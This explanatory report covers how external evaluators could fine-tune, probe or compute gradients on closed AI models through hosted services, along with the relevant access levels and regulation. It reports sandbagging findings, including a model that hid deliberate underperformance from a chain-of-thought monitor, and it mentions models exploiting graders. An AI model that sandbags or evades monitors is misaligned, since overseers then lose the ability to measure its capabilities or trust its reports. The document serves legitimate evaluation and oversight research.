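# Remote Fine-Tuning and Gradient Access for External Evaluators of Closed AI Models

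## Why outside evaluators want to train closed models

The companies that build the most capable AI models (the developers) keep most of them closed. Customers and researchers send text to the model over the internet and get text back, while the files that make up the model stay on the developer's servers. Government institutes and independent organisations (the evaluators) test some of these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, mostly by asking questions and marking the answers. Some tests require the evaluator to train the model further or calculate something from its internal workings. One way to allow this is a hosted service, where the evaluator specifies the job, the developer's servers run it, and the evaluator gets a result without holding the model.

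Suppose an institute gives a closed model 200 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, each with four options, and the model gets 60 right. Guessing would give about 50. The model may not know the biology. It may know it but refuse to help, since developers train their models to turn down such requests. Or it may be underperforming, either because the institute asked the questions badly or because the model is deliberately answering below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. All three explanations fit the same score, but the model is more dangerous if it has the knowledge, because someone who finds a way around the refusals can get at it.

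The institute can narrow this down without training anything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says it helps to query a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, and to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But a helpful-only model can still sandbag, or do badly on an unfamiliar kind of question. As another check, the institute could train the model on a few hundred similar questions with their correct answers, then test it on new ones. If the score jumps to 80%, and the training set was too small to teach the subject, the model probably already had the knowledge. Experiments are needed to determine how small the training set must be.

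### The basic terms

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called **weights**, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a piece of text. As the model processes a question, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called **activations**, which change with every question while the weights stay the same. It then gives each possible next word or symbol a probability. Suppose one of the institute's questions is about why a virus culture died, and the model gives the right answer, "B", a probability of only 0.2.

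The **loss** is a number for how wrong that prediction was. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, L = −ln p, which is about 1.61 when p is 0.2 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. The **gradient** lists, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training uses it to nudge each weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

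new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

where η is a small step size. An evaluator can also leave the weights alone and take the gradient with respect to the input or the activations, for instance to find which words in the question pushed the model away from B.

**Fine-tuning** repeats that training step on a finished model with a smaller, chosen dataset, such as the institute's few hundred biology questions. Saving the weights afterwards produces a **checkpoint**, a version of the model that can be tested like any other. A **probe** is a small classifier trained on activations. The institute might record activations while the model answers some questions normally and others under an instruction to fail, train a probe to tell the two apart, and then apply it to the real test. **Elicitation** is any effort to get a model to show the most it can do, from better wording of the questions to fine-tuning.

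### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for an evaluator's level of access come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines **black-box** access as the ability to choose and send inputs to the system and study the outputs. **Grey-box** access adds a limited view of the system's internals, such as some activations or word probabilities. **White-box** access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also defines a category important for hosted services, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

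Researchers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs on this scale. Casper and colleagues say it requires more than black-box or ordinary grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function as white-box access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, place it between querying a model and seeing its weights. Fine-tuning is hard to place because the scale mostly ranks how much of a model an evaluator can see, while fine-tuning is a way of changing the model. An evaluator can fine-tune a model through an online form without seeing any of its internals.

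Other items also fall into different categories in different papers. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists a model's written reasoning under grey-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues list it under black-box. Readers of an evaluation report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore can't be sure whether the evaluator could train the model, so a list of the permitted operations is more useful.

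### From structured access to a research API

The idea of doing such work on the developer's servers is older than most of the evaluations. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is mainly about how developers should release AI systems to users. Shevlane starts from the idea that a model is both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which they can use without owning a copy. Handing over the information is all or nothing. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot published without the last piece of code needed to produce text because its makers worried about offensive output. Users could either do nothing with it or find substitute code online and use the model without restriction. If the model stays on a server and people use it remotely, the developer has finer control and can withdraw access later.

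Shevlane wanted to limit how people use a model, and also to limit how they modify or reproduce it, so that nobody can remove the limits on use. The second kind of limit can conflict with evaluation, because an evaluator who trains away a model's refusals to see how it behaves without them is making exactly the sort of change the limit is meant to prevent. But Shevlane suggested ways to allow such work that already resemble a hosted service. Users could have a model fine-tuned remotely, with the developer vetting each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds. Outside researchers could upload a tool for analysing a model's internals, and the developer would run it and send back the results. He left open how deep the analysis could go before the results revealed too much about how to reproduce the model.

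Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what researchers would need from such an arrangement. They sorted access into five categories and checked which kinds the main commercial APIs provided. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which a program can send requests to a model automatically.)

| Category | What it covers | Commercially available in August 2023 |
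|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending prompts and reading replies; seeing the probabilities of possible next words; choosing how the model picks among them | Prompts and some choice of settings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; probabilities at OpenAI only, for up to five candidates |
| Fine-tuning | Training on example answers, with a custom loss function, or by reinforcement learning (training towards a reward) | Training on examples at OpenAI only, for its base GPT-3 models |
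| Inspecting | Viewing weights, activations or gradients; running calculations on them, such as probes | None |
| Modifying | Changing weights or activations, for example by setting part of the model to zero | None |
| "Meta" | Training data, checkpoints from training, families of related models, facts about design and training | Model families at OpenAI and Anthropic |

Researchers may be able to train a probe on a model's activations without seeing them. They may also learn something by switching off part of a model without knowing what values it held. A developer offering a hosted service could therefore let researchers compute on a model's internals without letting them see those internals.

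Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers to see what kinds of model access researchers used in practice. They began with papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and added relevant papers that cited them. In 32 of the 66, the researchers or their employer had built the model under study. Another 22 used openly available models. Only six relied on an API alone, and five of those were about evaluation. None of the papers on alignment (making models behave as intended) or interpretability (explaining how models work inside) relied on an API alone. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly in academia, said that access determined which projects they could take on. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but had no practical way to do so, because the APIs did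 not allow it and the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune.

Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many of the evaluations of the time, preferably with some fine-tuning first. The literature count is weak support for this, because researchers who can only send prompts will publish studies based on prompts. The interviews are better evidence. The researchers interviewed agreed that plenty of useful work remained to be done with inputs and outputs alone, but they expected this to change as models became more capable and the range of worrying behaviour widened. Some already wanted fine-tuning for evaluation, because a model may show certain abilities only after it. Bucknall and Trager add that the need is greatest if fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model learned in its original training rather than teaching it something new.

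They recommended that developers build a "research API" for outside researchers. It would offer:

- more information about each model
- output probabilities and a choice of sampling methods
- old versions that stay available
- families of related models
- fine-tuning, at least on example answers, with a clear account of the method

Trusted researchers who could show a need would get more flexible fine-tuning. Bucknall and Trager excluded inspecting and modifying a model's internals, because the information was sensitive and the methods that used it were immature. Under this plan, the biology institute could run its fine-tuning test but could not train its probe.

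Anderljung, Smith and colleagues soon supported the proposal in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). They wrote that outside evaluators need, among other things, the ability to fine-tune models, and they urged policymakers to develop a research API. They thought companies, a government body or a partnership of the two could build it, and a third party could manage it.

### The argument that queries are not enough

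Casper and colleagues were more critical of querying. They argued mainly that one bad answer can show that a model has a dangerous ability or flaw, but without further assumptions, no finite number of good answers can show that it doesn't. Evaluators can't try every possible input, so their results depend on their guesses about which ones matter. Tests of this kind have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

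Gradients let an evaluator search for harmful inputs systematically. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has only suppressed, sometimes with a small number of examples. Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal representations, can offer some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An evaluator who can only query a model has to try many conversations to see whether its answers change with the user's politics. If a probe cannot tell whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

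Much of this evidence comes from image classifiers and openly available models, so it shows what the methods can do in general more than what they would find in a closed frontier model. In one of the paper's examples, researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Gradients were clearly valuable here, but the attacks didn't require access to those of the closed models.

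Cen and Alur give more credit to black-box testing. They treat it as the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields evidence about the exact system being audited, exposes few trade secrets, and lets auditors apply one procedure to many systems. They accept that it has blind spots and that auditors will often need something more, but they think full access to everything behind a model is often unnecessary. Their main case study is a New York City law on bias in automated hiring tools, where an auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Queries work well for that comparison but much less well for the biology institute, which wants to know the most a determined person could get a model to do. A low score doesn't answer that question. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, and Casper and colleagues make the stronger case on dangerous abilities.

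Casper and colleagues also argue that developers can provide this access without giving up the weights, by letting evaluators run white-box methods through an API on a model that stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was an early, limited example, since customers could fine-tune the model without receiving its weights. In a more flexible version, which they take from earlier proposals, the evaluator writes and debugs a test with full access to a mock model, then submits it to run on the real one. They acknowledge that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure API is an open research problem. Almost two years later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had yet to pilot white-box access on a closed model.

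Whether a hosted service would settle the institute's question depends first on which operations the service allows. These could include training on example answers, training with a custom loss function, computing gradients and running probes. Evaluators would use each operation to answer different questions, and each places different demands on the developer.

External training also requires controls to protect both sides. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem in which each party needs something that the other wants to keep private. The developer worries about its weights and design. The evaluator worries that its test questions could end up in the model's training data, and in hosted training its data must pass through the developer's machines. Someone must also decide what happens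 to a checkpoint that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Finally, the results may be hard to trust, because the developer owns the servers, runs the job, chooses which version of the model to load, and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

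## What access evaluators have received and what the rules require

Outside evaluators have received several kinds of special access to closed models, but almost none of it has let them train one. The biology institute might get a model weeks before its release, in a version that never refuses and shows its reasoning, and still have no way to train it on a few hundred questions. Evaluation reports often fail to distinguish between these kinds of access.

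### Kinds of access that do not include training

Early querying means sending prompts to a model before launch. Evaluators use the model roughly as customers later will, but the developer gets their findings while it can still delay the release or add protections. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who have to wait for the public version may also face request limits and end up with too few answers for reliable statistics.

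A helpful-only model has been trained to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but the developer chose the data and the method. Testing such a model can establish how much of a low score comes from refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in September, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Astra scored 63%. Counting every refusal as correct raised its score to 90%, so whether it beat the expert baseline of 80% depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. An evaluator with a helpful-only version could ask the questions again and get answers to most of them.

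But removing refusals doesn't always raise a score. When OpenAI tested how well Astra predicts the effect of mutations on a protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version did slightly better, scoring 0.45 against the ordinary model's 0.42. These gaps are small and may be noise, but they are a reason not to treat a helpful-only score as the most a model can do.

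Developers can also switch off safeguards that sit outside the model. Many run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and replies and block dangerous ones. With these off, replies reach the evaluator unfiltered, but the model itself may still refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's capabilities with the classifiers off and also had access to helpful-only versions. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as known weaknesses. This access is valuable for testing the safeguards but does not change the model's weights.

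Evaluators also read a model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that this check has become weaker. When its researchers told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They then told it to avoid detection as well. A monitoring model that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can hide sandbagging but is little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted. Even so, the institute couldn't rule out sandbagging by finding nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning.

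Some evaluators see only a summary of a model's reasoning. AISI found that the summaries were missing for up to 80% of the output on long simulated cyberattacks.

The word "checkpoint" also causes confusion. A developer saves many versions of a model during training and may let an evaluator send prompts to some of them, for example to see when a dangerous ability first appeared. In system cards, "checkpoint" often just means a version from before release. An evaluator with access to one can usually query it, but can't download it or train it further.

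### The record by developer

OpenAI has published the fullest description of its arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a post from November of that year, describes what the company had offered to outside assessors:

- early checkpoints, before release
- selected results from OpenAI's own evaluations
- models with fewer safeguards, so that biology and cybersecurity testers could compare results with and without them
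- helpful-only models, which biology experts used to try out scenarios of their own
- direct access to the chain of thought, for several organisations
- a promise not to retain the evaluator's data, where the work needed it

By default, assessors get a model that is ready for the public, and OpenAI provides more access when an evaluation requires it. The post does not list fine-tuning, activations or gradients among the kinds of access it provides. It does describe a large experiment in which OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's staff ran the training, and outside experts reviewed the methods and results. OpenAI chose this arrangement because, it said, few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such work. That reason is fair for worst-case training at full scale,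 but it applies much less to a fine-tuning job with a few hundred questions, particularly if the job runs on the developer's servers.

The Astra card, ten months later, describes a similar range of access. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions, one of them helpful-only, and two versions with safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version and could see its reasoning on two of those days. AISI read the model's raw reasoning and tested how it behaved in simulated cybersecurity work. The security company Irregular ran attack exercises. OpenAI's accounts of these tests don't mention evaluators fine-tuning the model or having access to its activations or gradients.

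Less is documented about the access Anthropic has given evaluators. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cites external testing by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. Anthropic reports that METR's findings agreed with its own view that the model poses a low risk in automated AI research. This statement does not describe what METR could do with the model.

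Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", a commitment that doesn't specify the kind of access they would get. For Meta and xAI, the clear cases of training access are models with published weights. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune Meta's Llama models or some older versions of xAI's Grok, but this doesn't show what evaluators can do with either company's closed models.

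In the table, "not established" means that the evidence for that row neither reports such access nor rules it out.

| Developer | Access reported for outside evaluators | Fine-tuning by evaluators | Activations or gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: pre-release and helpful-only versions; classifiers off for biology capability tests; visible reasoning for some testers | None reported | None reported |
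| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: testing by METR, access unspecified. Earlier: versions of its safety classifiers for UK and US government institutes | Not established | Not established |
| Google DeepMind | Unreleased models for AISI | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Not established for closed models | Open-weight Llama models only | Open-weight Llama models only |
| xAI | Not established for closed models | Some older open-weight Grok models only | Some older open-weight Grok models only |

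If a document doesn't mention a type of access, readers can't tell whether the evaluator had it. The developer may have refused, or the evaluator may never have asked or may have had too little time to use a training service. The evaluator may also have had access that a confidentiality agreement stops it from describing. Charnock and colleagues, who surveyed public evaluation reports, accept that developers may provide more access than those reports reveal.

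Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether an institute tested a model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter in which the lawmakers complained that Google would not confirm whether AISI had taken part in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments.

### Washington's request to withhold models from the UK

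In September 2026 the argument shifted from what kind of access evaluators should get to whether a leading evaluator would get new models at all. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites reports by Politico and Bloomberg that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

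Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, announcing that only certain US organisations could use it. The request also affected models that the two companies launched on 22 September, which *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had published AISI's findings on Astra.

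The administration then changed course, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the decision covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher writes that Washington had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while most other reports describe a request. The difference matters legally, but AISI lost access to at least one model either way.

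The institute could do little because it has no legal power to compel a developer to provide a model. Developers have voluntarily let it test their models since it was created in 2023. Narayan was preparing changes to a British cybersecurity bill at the time of the reversal, but those changes concerned critical infrastructure companies' reporting of AI-related security breaches.

None of the reports suggests that the dispute was about fine-tuning or gradients, but it shows a weakness in any hosted service that depends on the developer's goodwill. Shevlane counted the ability to withdraw access as an advantage of keeping a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer could then stop misuse. A developer can cut off an evaluator in the same way, because it or a government wants to. An institute relying on the service for a series of training experiments would lose more than one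 planning a few days of prompting.

### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code of Practice

European rules come closest to a written standard for evaluator access. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on evaluators.

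The Code's signatories agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time. The Code offers three standards for what is appropriate. "Best practice" is what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. "The state of the art" is the forefront of research and practice, and "more innovative" methods go beyond that. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the Code doesn't specify which kinds of model access fall under each standard.

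The Code is more definite about time, giving at least 20 business days as the appropriate period for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with Astra. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the window was short and the model frequently remarked that it was probably in a test. The shorter periods do not prove that either developer broke the Code, since the 20 days apply to most evaluations, not all. But a training experiment would be very hard to fit into three days, because the evaluator has to prepare the data, run the job, diagnose and rerun any failed attempts, and test the result.

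Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap with three access levels, which they match to the Code's three standards. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Time | Matching standard | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including helpful-only versions and training checkpoints; read its reasoning; switch safety classifiers on or off | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
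| AL2 | Fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data; see output probabilities; change the sampling method; see the classifiers' responses | At least 20 business days | The state of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Fine-tune it with a custom loss function; view and change activations; compute gradients; inspect the classifiers directly | More than 20 business days | More innovative | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

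The levels also cover information about the model. At AL1 an evaluator would learn, for instance, which dangerous topics the training data included. At AL3 it would get the developer's full internal evaluation reports.

Under this scheme, the institute's test on a few hundred questions needs AL2. The level needed for its sandbagging probe, which uses activations, is less clear. Charnock and colleagues classify observing some activations as grey-box access, the same category as ordinary fine-tuning, but they leave activations out of AL2 and include them only at AL3, together with gradients. A developer that follows the levels literally could offer fine-tuning and still refuse the access needed for even the simplest probe.

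A more serious problem is that tying the levels to current practice could keep that practice from ever changing. Custom losses and gradients count as "more innovative" partly because no outside evaluator had yet used them on a closed model, and a developer could cite that classification as a reason not to offer them. The evidence that fine-tuning is already "state of the art" is also rather weak. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 fine-tuning documentation, which describes a service for customers, but no case in which an evaluator could train a new frontier model without restrictions on the data.

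The purpose of the rules provides a better argument for fine-tuning access. Signatories must try not to underestimate a model or miss sandbagging, and they must test whether their safeguards hold up against someone trying to defeat them. Fine-tuning can help with all of this. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, because remote access and confidentiality agreements can deal with most of the security risk. They also note that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" may not be enough to comply with the Code, and that others may read the Code differently.

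### The Commission's own powers

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a power that AISI lacks, to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's documents leave the developer's compliance in doubt, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. The Commission can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that doesn't provide access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

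Article 92 does not mention fine-tuning or gradients. The phrase "other suitable technical means" seems broad enough to include a hosted training job, at least where the Commission can explain why queries would not answer its question. A developer might object that the Act lets the Commission examine only the model as it exists, and that training produces a different one. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission selects experts, to implementing rules, which would be the natural place to settle whether training is allowed.

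Article 92 covers only the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a nonprofit working on its own, or AISI, would still have to negotiate with the developer.

### The AEF-1 standard and American commitments

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the property being tested. They should also get relevant information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues report that the Forum more specifically recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can.

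The recommendation is a sensible minimum. If customers can change a model's behaviour by training it, an evaluator who can only query the original is not testing everything the developer sells. The recommendation helps less when customers can't train the model, because an evaluator may still want to fine-tune it to find out whether it is hiding an ability.

In the United States, access to models before release still depends mostly on voluntary arrangements. Leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which Butcher describes as self-regulation. In October, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to Rozen. That duty doesn't give anyone outside the company access to a model or a way to train it.

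A California law requires large developers to publish how much third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments. This should give the public more information, but the law does not require developers to give evaluators access.

### A helpful-only model without fine-tuning

Suppose a developer gives the biology institute a helpful-only model for 20 business days, with the classifiers off and the reasoning visible, but refuses to run any fine-tuning. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, this looks like AL1, as long as the institute also gets the checkpoints and information that level requires. They would accept AL1 for a minor update, but suggest AL2, which includes fine-tuning, for a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor. Under AEF-1, by contrast, the institute should have fine-tuning if the developer sells it to customers, however small the update.

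The developer has a reasonable case. Its helpful-only model already lacks the refusals, which are the most obvious reason for a misleadingly low score. Letting outsiders train the model would take staff time and create more versions to keep secure. If the institute's main worry is a customer who gets round the refusals with a clever prompt, a model with no refusals is a good stand-in for what that customer would have.

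How much the missing fine-tuning matters depends on the helpful-only model's score. The ordinary model got 60 of the institute's 200 questions right, little better than guessing. If the helpful-only model gets 150, the institute will know that the model understands the biology, and a training experiment could hardly make that finding more worrying. If it gets 62, the institute will have ruled out refusals as the main explanation for the low score, but little else. Astra's results show that even a clean chain of thought would not exclude sandbagging. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that its evaluations give a lower bound, and that further fine-tuning could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers saw.

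Access to the helpful-only model is appropriate for finding out how much the refusals hide. It is not enough to support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, especially if the developer intends to release the model based on that claim. A workable rule would be to start with the helpful-only model and add fine-tuning access when the score is low and the release depends on it. The developer would then take on the extra burden only where the result could change the decision. But it would need to have the training service ready in advance, because building one after the first results could easily use up the 20 days.

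## Which kinds of fine-tuning a hosted service can allow

OpenAI has for several years let paying customers fine-tune some of its closed models on its servers, and the biology institute's job would follow much the same steps. Services differ in how much of the training the user controls, which affects what an evaluator can conclude from the result.

### A training job from start to finish

Suppose the institute has 300 new biology questions with correct answers and keeps its original 200 for testing. It writes the 300 into a text file, one example per line, each with a question and the desired reply. Following OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, it uploads the file and receives a file identifier. It then requests a training job, specifying the file, the model and the training method. It can also specify a second file of validation questions, which the server uses to measure progress but not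 to train. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones.

The server checks the file's format and may also screen it for harmful material. It then loads the model and repeats the training step. In OpenAI's worked example, the job made ten full passes, or epochs, through a tiny file of questions about the weather. It processed 1,700 tokens (words or parts of words) in total and finished in about 15 minutes, though larger jobs take hours.

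When the job ends, the server returns an identifier for the new model, which the institute uses in its requests in place of the usual model name. The institute can send its 200 test questions to both the original and trained models and compare the scores. OpenAI also saves a checkpoint after each epoch but keeps only the last three. Each checkpoint has its own identifier and is listed with its loss and accuracy on the validation questions. The identifiers work only as long as the developer keeps the models.

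### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Training lowers this loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ wₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and xₜ for the token at position t. The factor wₜ is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the question, so the model learns to answer questions and not to write them.

This is enough for the institute's main test of whether a little training brings out knowledge that ordinary questions did not reveal. An evaluator could also train the model on examples of complying with harmful requests, to see how easily training removes its refusals.

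A higher score may only mean that the model learned the format of the test. As a control, the institute could train a second copy on questions in the same format about an unrelated subject. If that copy improves just as much on the biology test, its gain can't have come from the 300 biology questions, and the model probably knew the biology already. If only the first copy improves, the institute still has to work out whether the questions taught the model biology or helped it use what it already knew.

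### Preference training

Some tasks have no single right answer. The institute might ask for written advice about a failed virus culture and have virologists choose the better of two replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs:

L(θ) = − log σ( β [ log (p_θ(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log (p_θ(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

The question is x, the preferred reply is y⁺ and the rejected reply is y⁻. The model before training is p_ref, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the model being trained is identical to p_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. A higher β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, customers can set β.

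An evaluator could use direct preference optimization (DPO) to test whether a user could train away a model's refusals, by pairing each refusal with a helpful reply and marking the helpful one as better. DPO can also test for hidden ability. If the model writes both replies and virologists only choose the better one, they teach it much less than they would by writing an answer themselves. A large improvement would then suggest that the model could already write good advice but usually didn't.

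### Reinforcement learning with the evaluator's grader

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the average score:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from p_θ(· | x)

R is the score the grader gives to answer y. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer supplies the grader, which can be a check for matching text, a Python script, another model acting as a judge, or a combination of these. An evaluator can therefore train a model on a task that the evaluator can grade but couldn't solve, such as breaking into a simulated computer network.

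Suppose the model answers one question eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each score to get the "advantage", which is +0.75 for the two right answers and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. The server then updates the model to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

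If all eight answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. OpenAI warns customers that reinforcement fine-tuning can't improve a model with a 0% success rate. This seriously limits tests for sandbagging, because a model that deliberately gets every question wrong never earns a reward. An evaluator therefore can't treat a flat score as proof that the model lacks the ability. The evaluator could first use supervised fine-tuning to get some correct answers and then switch to reinforcement learning.

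The institute's multiple-choice questions are also a poor fit for this method. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so training would often reward lucky guesses. OpenAI suggests rewriting such questions to take open-ended answers. It also warns that a model may learn to exploit the grader and score well without being correct, so the institute's biologists would need to read a sample of the answers.

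OpenAI's design also has a privacy drawback. A customer who grades with a Python script includes the script's source code in the job request, so the institute would give the developer its marking scheme as well as its questions.

### Low-level training calls

OpenAI's customers choose a method from a menu and submit a complete job. Tinker, a training service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in 2025, gives users finer control. The user writes the training program on an ordinary computer and sends each step to the company's servers. Tinker's models are all open-weight, but a developer could use the same kind of interface for a closed model.

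The call reference, *TrainingClient*, covers five basic operations:

- Forward pass: run the model on the user's data and return the loss.
- Forward and backward pass: also compute the gradients.
- Optimiser step: use the gradients to change the weights.
- Save: store a checkpoint, with an expiry time if the user wants one.
- Sample: generate text from the trained model.

With these calls, the institute could test the model every few training steps and plot its score. If the score jumped from 30% to 75% after the first 40 questions, it would be hard to argue that the training had taught the model virology. A slow climb over all 300 questions would make that more plausible. OpenAI's service keeps checkpoints from only the last three epochs, so after a ten-epoch job the institute couldn't plot the early part of the curve, which it needs most. It could run several shorter jobs instead, at extra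 cost.

For reinforcement learning, Tinker's user collects the answers and scores them on their own machine, so the grader can stay private. The server then needs to correct for small differences between the model that wrote the answers, q, and the model in training, p_θ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* describes two built-in ways to do this. The simpler one weights each advantage A by the ratio ρ = p_θ(y)/q(y). The other, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far the model can move, by maximising the average of

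min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, making it likelier still earns nothing. Thinking Machines Lab fixed ε at 0.2, so even a fairly open service had settings that users of its built-in loss couldn't change.

### Custom losses

Tinker also accepts loss functions that users write themselves, which would be useful to the institute. Earlier, the model gave B, the right answer to the virus-culture question, a probability of only 0.2. Suppose it gave A 0.10, C 0.06 and D 0.04, and the remaining 0.60 went to words that begin a refusal. Ordinary supervised training would raise B's probability partly by making refusals less likely. That would make the test hard to interpret, because the institute wants to know whether the model can tell the right answer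 from the wrong ones.

The institute can instead divide each letter's probability by 0.40, the total for all four. B then has a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 instead of 1.61. The model already gives the right answer a higher probability than any other letter, but it mostly refuses to answer. Training on this loss affects only the choice among the letters.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* includes a loss of this kind and explains how the two computers divide the work:

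1. The institute's computer sends the question and the four letters to the server.
2. The server runs the model and returns the logarithm of each letter's probability.
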